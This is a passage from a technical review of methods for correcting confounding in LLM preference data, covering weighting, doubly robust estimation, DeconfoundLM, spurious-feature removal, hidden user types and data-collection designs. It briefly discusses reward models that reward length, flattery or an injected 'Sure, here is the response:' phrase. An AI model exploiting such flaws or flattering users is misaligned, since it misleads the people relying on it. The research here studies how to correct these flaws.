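At ρ = 0.9, the method works well and gives the correct weighted share preferring compliance, 0.50. At ρ = 0.999, ten people represent half the population, so one wrong click by any of them moves the estimate by 5 percentage points. As ρ approaches 1, the weight grows without limit. Developers can cap the weights, but this moves the estimate back towards the pooled figure.

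This example has only two types of prompt. In real data, a model has to estimate the weights, which must reflect every text feature related to both the objective and the preference. Some weights may then be very large even if the overall matching rate looks moderate.

### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also train an outcome model to predict the labels, then use weighting only to correct its mistakes. This is called doubly robust estimation, because it needs either the weights or the outcome model to be right, and not both. In Lin and colleagues' method, the estimated value is

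average of weight × (rating − predicted rating), over the rated texts, plus average predicted rating, over texts that the language model would write.

For the risky prompts at ρ = 0.9, suppose the outcome model correctly predicts that 10% of safety judges prefer compliance but predicts 50% for helpfulness judges, when the true figure is 90%. Its average prediction for the population is 0.30. Helpfulness judges supply a tenth of the labels, each with a weight of 5, and the model's average error on those labels is 0.40, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and the estimate becomes 0.50. If the outcome model had been right, its errors would have averaged zero and even wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. But at ρ = 1.0, no helpfulness judge contributes a label, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.30.

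Lin and colleagues tested the method on short texts about the 2019–2020 democracy protests in Hong Kong. Each text combined two or three attributes, such as bravery or mistreatment, chosen at random from seven. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the US should support Hong Kong. In the confounded condition, the researchers trained the outcome model on ratings with their signs reversed, while the weighted part of the method used the correct ratings. The reversal significantly worsened a language model that relied on the outcome model alone, but not the doubly robust version. Without the reversal, weighting alone did better than the doubly robust version, perhaps because these ratings are hard to predict.

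The protection came from a clean dataset in which texts were randomly assigned to readers. Ordinary chat logs contain no such randomised data. Lin and colleagues note that the method can also work without randomisation if the developer knows all the confounders, but that this is rare for text. They leave paired comparisons to future work.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) mentions a more recent doubly robust method that handles pairs. The paper's causal graph has the prompt as the confounder and the pair of responses as the treatment, and it doesn't include the user's objective. Adjusting for the prompt compares responses fairly among the people who write that prompt, so it estimates the askers' preference, which is 0.18 in the example. For unrecorded confounders, the paper suggests sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden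 confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, and bounds instead of a single estimate.

### Subtracting the effect of a known confounder

Companies hold large records of how people responded to headlines, listings and posts, and *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how such records can mislead a model. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and fine-tuned models on the data. A model trained to imitate the answers produced the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its outputs, close to the expected one in seven, while a model trained with DPO to prefer high-scoring answers produced it in 21.2%.

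His correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate terms:

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + noise.

One correction estimates the confounder's effect, subtracts it from the outcome, and trains on the remainder. In a simulation, models wrote sports headlines whose popularity depended on positive sentiment and on which team they mentioned. In the harder condition, popular topics also tended to have negative headlines, so uncorrected popularity was almost unrelated to sentiment.

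| Training signal | Sentiment, easier condition | Sentiment, harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outcome | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Raw outcome, with topic popularity in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the harder condition, subtracting the confounder's effect was enough, but giving the model the confounder as an input was not. However, the simulated outcome is a sum of separate terms, as the subtraction method assumes.

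That assumption is also why DeconfoundLM doesn't help when one person compares two answers to the same prompt. A term that depends only on the person is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the comparison and subtracting it changes nothing. The term didn't cancel in the Monday experiment because the two answers in a pair could come from different days. A single number per person also can't represent an interaction between the person and the answer, such as the difference in how much doctors and laypeople value jargon.

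### Methods built for misleading response features

Many reward models overvalue length or flattery, and several methods try to remove such features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the representation of a text into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. An adversary predicts the preference from the other part, and gradient reversal removes information about preferences from that part. A penalty limits how much information the part used for the reward can hold. The Adversarial model also uses gradient reversal, but for a different purpose.

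The researchers tested the method by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. On test data where the phrase no longer helped predict which response was chosen, a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than after training on clean data. The drop was only 1.7 points for a model trained with their method.

This robustness is unlikely to extend to confounded prompts. The method keeps whatever predicts the label most efficiently. If doctors write most of the technical questions, then the combination of a technical question and a dense answer predicts the label very well, so by that standard it belongs in the part that sets the reward. Yang and colleagues include no variable for the user or the objective, and they test the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF only under each half's original objective.

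Ng and colleagues tested the version of their method that needs a named bias, not the version that relies on differences between labellers. In one experiment, the preferred answers in the training data often began with "Yes, you are right." Their reward model's worst accuracy across a range of test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In another experiment, shoe reviews that mentioned colour were positive and those that mentioned size were negative. The worst accuracy was 60% for their model and 31% for the ordinary one.

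In both cases, everyone can agree that the feature shouldn't count. That isn't true of prompt type, so naming it as the bias would carry the same risk as the adversary. *BA-DPO* (2026), which corrects for individual annotators' biases, argues that preference data can't determine which features are biases and which are part of quality. The developer therefore has to declare this in advance, and should involve the people affected by the decision.

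### When nobody has recorded the objective

Multihead, the adversary, CDPO and weighting by objective all require the objective behind each label to be known, but chat logs rarely contain it. Le and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring objectives from a user's history, demographics or stated reasons.

One approach is to assume a few hidden types of user and let the algorithm find them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes extensions of DPO that alternate between guessing each user's type and training a policy for each type on the labels that users of that type probably gave. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports an early toy example in which a mixture of two models recovered the separate preferences of two annotators without a record of who gave which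 label. This worked because the researchers supplied the correct model of how the annotators choose.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a broad class of methods, including most practical training procedures, cannot learn from anonymous labels how much reward differences vary from person to person. Two labels from the same person are enough to get around this limit, because a model can then learn how often the same person makes a given pair of choices.

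When users choose their own prompts, an estimate of a user's type also has to account for the prompt. Suppose someone writes a risky prompt at ρ = 0.9 and prefers compliance. An algorithm that uses only the label assigns a 90% probability to this person being a helpfulness judge. But only one in ten people who write such prompts is a helpfulness judge, so the correct probability is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

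At ρ = 1.0, an algorithm of this kind may not find the two types of user, because a single type that likes compliance on ordinary prompts and refusal on risky ones fits every label as well as two types do, however many labels each person gives.

| Method | What it assumes | What it estimates | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihead | Known objectives, and text features that serve all of them | Preference under each objective | Combinations of objective and prompt that never occur |
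| Adversarial | The same, and that features revealing the objective don't affect preferences | Preference under each objective | Missing combinations, and real prompt effects that training erases |
| CDPO | Known confounders, overlap, and in practice the same label under every objective | Population average in theory, askers' preference in practice | Confounding where people with different objectives disagree |
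| Weighting | Overlap, and either known objectives or random assignment | Population average | Missing combinations, and large random errors when combinations are rare |
| Doubly robust estimation | Correct weights or a correct outcome model | Population average | Missing combinations that the outcome model predicts wrongly |
| DeconfoundLM | A known confounder whose effect is separate from the text's | Effect of a text on a rating or click | Objectives that change which answer a person prefers |
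| Removing response features | A way to tell unwanted features from wanted ones | Reward without the unwanted features | The link between objectives and prompts |
| Hidden user types | A few types, and several labels per person or a correct model of choice | Preference under each inferred type | Types that the labels don't distinguish, and missing combinations |

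## Collecting data in which prompts and goals are separated

No training method can supply judgements that nobody made, such as which response to a red-teaming prompt a person judging helpfulness would choose. A developer can obtain them only by changing who judges what. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard as controlled experiments in which a representative population judges randomly assigned prompts and responses. Cheaper designs satisfy some of the same assumptions.

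| Design | What it restores | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assign prompts at random | Unconfoundedness, and overlap for prompts in the pool | Which groups disagree, unless the developer records objectives |
| Have many people judge each prompt | A direct measure of disagreement | Confounding, if people choose which prompts to judge |
| Exchange some prompts between groups | Overlap between the groups | Imprecision, if the exchanged share is small |
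| Record objectives or reasons | Unconfoundedness within each objective | Combinations of objective and prompt that never occur |
| Generate pairs that differ in one feature | Latent positivity for that feature | The link between objectives and prompts |

Randomising the responses does not randomise the prompts. On Chatbot Arena, the visitor writes the prompt and the platform draws two models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors learn the models' names only after voting. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the prompts still depend on who writes them, and most of the questions typical of doctors still come from doctors.

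An exchange of prompts should also be random, because laypeople who receive a technical question at random represent laypeople in general better than those who chose to ask one. Many datasets already contain a few laypeople who asked technical questions, but their preferences are probably unusual. For example, someone who has spent months reading journals about a relative's illness probably likes jargon more than most laypeople do.

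*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used a small design of this kind. Six annotators compared answers to coding prompts. Each annotator judged on behalf of two described users and saw both original and personalised prompts, so neither user was tied to one type of prompt. However, the labels are the annotators' guesses about what those users would prefer.

### Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment dataset combines shared prompts with prompts that people wrote themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person first judged responses to prompts prepared in advance, then wrote their own. They chose among four responses at each turn and wrote every prompt after the first turn themselves. At least ten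 people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

Half of the annotators completed at least 26 conversations, so a researcher can check whether people who ask about different things also disagree when they judge the same prompt. This analysis could show how strongly preferences and prompts are linked, but Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work.

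The shared prompts also avoid many of the subjects where objectives conflict most, because the researchers told the language model that drafted them to leave out physical health, politics, misinformation and online safety, among other topics. The dataset therefore has no shared prompts like the doctor's dosing question or a request for help with a bank robbery. For their own prompts, annotators received the same instruction as in PRISM, to talk about something important to them or related to their values. This covers a narrower range of prompts than everyday use.

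### Shared prompts need contrasting responses

Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey that comes close to assigning prompts by lottery. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60 on everyday matters such as travel and writing, so about 1,000 people per country judged each prompt. For each prompt, they chose among a language model's default response and three others that the researchers had selected to express different values.

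The analysis uses two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. This range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

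Developers usually create the responses in a preference dataset by sampling them independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance that a set of four responses contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Zhang and colleagues measured the same average across models for traditional answers, and found a survival answer in 30% of sets. People who wanted either kind of answer had no way to show it when their set didn't include one.

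Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes a response less likely to enter the set if a similar one is already there. They implemented this by asking one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a response expressing traditional values rose to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn from such sets. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and generated the responses in three ways. GPT-4o picked the response in each set that best expressed a chosen value, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on those choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the 8-billion-parameter model expressed the value better after DPO fine-tuning than before, with 50% meaning no change.

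| Value to be learned | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Changing the instruction to one model helped much more than sampling from 21 models, with some exceptions. In one, the researchers put ten examples in the same model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and the score for survival values was 43% with negatively correlated samples and 49% with samples from the 21 models.

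The same judge labelled all three datasets, so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses. But the sampling instruction asked for responses with diverse values, and the test measured values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence against independent sampling is stronger than their evidence for the remedy, which they haven't tested on other kinds of preference. For example, four answers to a medical question could express different values and all be full of jargon.

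Shared prompts are therefore not enough if the responses don't differ in the feature being studied. Suppose researchers randomly assign a dosing question to 500 doctors and 500 laypeople, but each person compares two dense answers. The value of density cancels out of the comparison, so the 1,000 labels can't show whether laypeople would have preferred a plain answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a stricter kind of contrast, in which the two responses differ in a single feature. For the dosing question, both answers could contain the same facts at the same length, with only one using clinical terms. To summarise the results, they suggest the average marginal component effect. In their version, this is the probability that people prefer the response with the feature when everything else is equal, averaged over the other features of the texts:

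AMCE = ∫ E[L(feature present in y, absent in y'; all other features = z)] m(z) dz.

The analyst chooses the weights m(z), and the weighted average can hide an interaction. If 80% of people prefer the shorter summary and 20% prefer the shorter story, equal weights give 50%, the same result as if nobody cared about length. A developer who wants to know how prompts change preferences should report each type of prompt separately.

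Single-feature pairs are also hard to write, since removing a clinical term often makes an answer longer or less precise. They can test only features the developer has thought of. Negatively correlated sampling can reveal unexpected differences, but its responses differ in many ways, so it is harder to tell which difference people cared about.

### Asking for reasons

Annotators could also explain their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduce ReCouPLe, which trains a reward model on choices together with the reasons for them. They tested it on simulated robots.

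In one task, a robot arm has to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red during training, so a reward model can predict every label by rewarding red. Each comparison comes with the reason that "the cube is larger". A frozen language model converts this reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and a trainable network converts each recording of the robot's movements into another list, φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

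φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The task description supplies a third list, θ, and each part contributes its product with θ to the reward. Training requires the contribution of φ∥ to explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, it also penalises any difference between recordings A and B in the contribution of the remainder:

penalty = (φ⊥(A)·θ − φ⊥(B)·θ)².

Another term keeps φ∥ from determining the whole reward. The researchers trained the reward model on two tasks together, picking up a cube and placing it, with 1,000 comparisons per task. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the model still gave the correct recording the higher reward.

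| Reward model | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons as an extra training target | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (strict version) | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Adding reasons as an extra training target hardly helped, so the gain depends on how ReCouPLe uses the reasons. It probably also depends on the cubes' colours being swapped between the tasks. If the larger cube had been red in both, the direction labelled "larger" could have represented colour instead of size.

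Accuracy on the picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. It rose to 86.7% with 16 different phrasings of the reason, and to 91.3% with 2,000 comparisons per task. But in an experiment with four tasks, the strict version of the method scored lower on pulling a cube (86.0%) than a model trained without reasons (90.7%).

These results leave many questions unanswered for language models. The reasons came from a program that had correct information about which feature determined the label, whereas a person who prefers a dense answer may say it is more complete when its confident tone persuaded them. Reasons about a response may also fail to remove confounding. "It uses the correct clinical terms" identifies the feature, but a reward model can still learn that everyone who asks a technical question wants clinical terms. "I'm a pharmacist and need the exact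 dose" is more useful because it reveals the objective. Developers should therefore ask people what they need the answer for, as well as why they chose it. The explanations in Community Alignment would allow a first test on text.

Writing reasons takes time, so Hwang and colleagues suggest requesting them only where they would be most informative. This is a form of active querying, in which an algorithm chooses what to ask a person next. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking for reasons when the model is most uncertain about which features matter. But a reward model can be highly confident and wrong about combinations of objective and prompt that are missing from its training data, so the algorithm should also look for rare combinations. If it only chose which of their own prompts users rate, objectives and prompts would remain linked.

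### Judging prompts that other people wrote

A drawback of all designs that move prompts between people is that the judge may have no use for the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that their survey participants might have applied different criteria to their own prompts. Several studies have compared prompt writers' verdicts with those of outside experts.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) and *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, checked users' votes this way. *BigCodeArena* (2025) did the same for programming, with experts who ran the code before voting.

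| Dataset | Agreement between users and outside experts | Agreement between outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | 72% to 83% | 79% and 90% in two sets of comparisons |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80% and 86% for two experts | 83% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 72% | 77% |

The experts agreed with users almost as often as with each other. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, which would make the outsider's judgment the better one. But these rates are averages, and the disagreements could be concentrated on prompts where people's needs differ. For example, 90% agreement on four fifths of the prompts and 40% on the rest would also average 80%.

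Outsiders are much worse at guessing users' ratings when the conversation is personal. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025), crowdworkers talked with chatbots and rated how much they liked the conversations. Other people then rated 96 of those conversations as if they had been the user. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.35 for conversations about factual topics and only 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences. The outsiders also agreed little with each other, so part of this gap is noise.

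Outsiders aren't very accurate at guessing someone else's preferences either. In the 300 cases from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, the majority view of three annotators matched the described person's survey answer 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders identified a writer's emotions better if they were demographically similar to the writer. A developer could use this to choose better judges, but giving prompts to people who resemble their authors would restore the link that the exchange was meant to break.

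Prompt authors can also misjudge how useful an answer is. In a crossword experiment from *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), users found one model significantly more helpful than the others, yet it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles.

Lack of expertise is a further problem. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared specially trained annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time. In the rest, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Inexperience may therefore make preferences less clear more often than it reverses them, at least for general knowledge, logic and mathematics, though questions about drug doses could be different. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, a second expert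 from a closely related field tended to agree with the first. Exchanging dosing questions between cardiologists and family doctors would thus give more reliable labels but reveal nothing about laypeople.

People may also state preferences they don't hold because the task requires an answer. Random clicks pull every group's recorded share towards 50%, as with Cai and Li's careless users, so groups judging exchanged prompts look more alike than they are. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that such votes are often indistinguishable from honest votes on close calls, and suggests that asking for a written reason may discourage them. Offering a "no preference" option would also help.

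### Auditing an existing dataset

Before collecting new data, a developer can check how serious the confounding is by training a classifier to predict each judge's objective or group from the prompt alone. If nobody recorded objectives, the developer first has to survey a sample of users. The classifier should be trained on some people and tested on others, so it can't succeed by recognising an individual's writing habits. Its accuracy should also be compared with that of always guessing the most common label. If 90% of users are laypeople, a classifier that always answers "layperson" is right 90% of the time without using the prompt at all.

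The next step is to count the mismatched examples for each kind of prompt, the people who contributed them, and the response pairs that differ in a relevant way. A thousand mismatched examples provide much less information if they come from five people or if the two responses in each pair are nearly the same.

The developer then takes a few hundred prompts, with their original responses, and has each judged by randomly chosen people from its author's group and from the other group. Disagreement between the author and others in the same group shows the effect of judging someone else's prompt, plus ordinary inconsistency. Any further disagreement from the other group reflects the difference in objectives. Without judges from the author's group, the developer couldn't tell these effects apart. The new labels also serve as a test set of mismatched examples for the reward model.

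Together, these checks give a rough estimate of the bias. In the earlier example with a matching rate of 0.9, an 80-point disagreement between the groups made the pooled share wrong by 32 points. If the groups differ by only 5 points in the exchange, the error is 2 points, and the developer can probably leave the data alone.

### What 3,000 mismatched comparisons can buy

Suppose a developer has a budget for 30,000 comparisons and exchanges prompts at random so that 10% of them are mismatched. Half of these 3,000 mismatched comparisons come from helpfulness judges on risky prompts and half from safety judges on ordinary prompts. The table shows how precisely the developer can estimate the share of helpfulness judges who prefer compliance on risky prompts. The margins of error are for 95% confidence and assume independent labels and a share near 50%.

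| Estimate | Useful comparisons | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all risky prompts | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |
| The same, if only 15% of the pairs contrast compliance with refusal | 225 | ±6.5 points |
| Average within each of 20 topics | 75 per topic | ±11 points |
| The same, if only 15% of the pairs contrast compliance with refusal | 11 per topic | ±30 points |

A 10% exchange is enough to show whether helpfulness judges mostly want compliance or refusal on risky prompts. It can also show large differences between topics if the responses are well chosen, but otherwise it shows almost nothing about individual topics.

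The margin of error also depends on the number of judges. Suppose any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. If 30 people give 50 labels each, the 1,500 labels are only as informative as 1,500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 254 independent ones, and the margin for the overall average grows from 2.5 to 6.1 points. If 300 people give five labels each, the margin is 3.0 points.

The same 3,000 comparisons may not be enough to train a good reward model. In the experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, training on that many mismatched examples raised the simplest model's accuracy on new mismatched examples by only one percentage point. The developer also needs to keep some comparisons for testing. Setting aside 1,000 would let the developer measure accuracy to within about 3 percentage points but leave 2,000 for training.

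If the 30,000 comparisons already exist, adding 3,750 mismatched ones would raise their share to 20%. Collecting that many mismatched comparisons at the old rate would take 37,500 new comparisons. A developer who hasn't started could assign all the prompts at random and get 15,000 mismatched comparisons for the same number of labels, but would have few judgements from people who needed the answers. Assigning only some of the prompts at random would provide some of each. Under any of these designs, the exchange can't show how people judge the kinds of prompt it leaves out, so a developer who excludes medical questions for safety reasons will still not know what the patient with the hospital letter would prefer.
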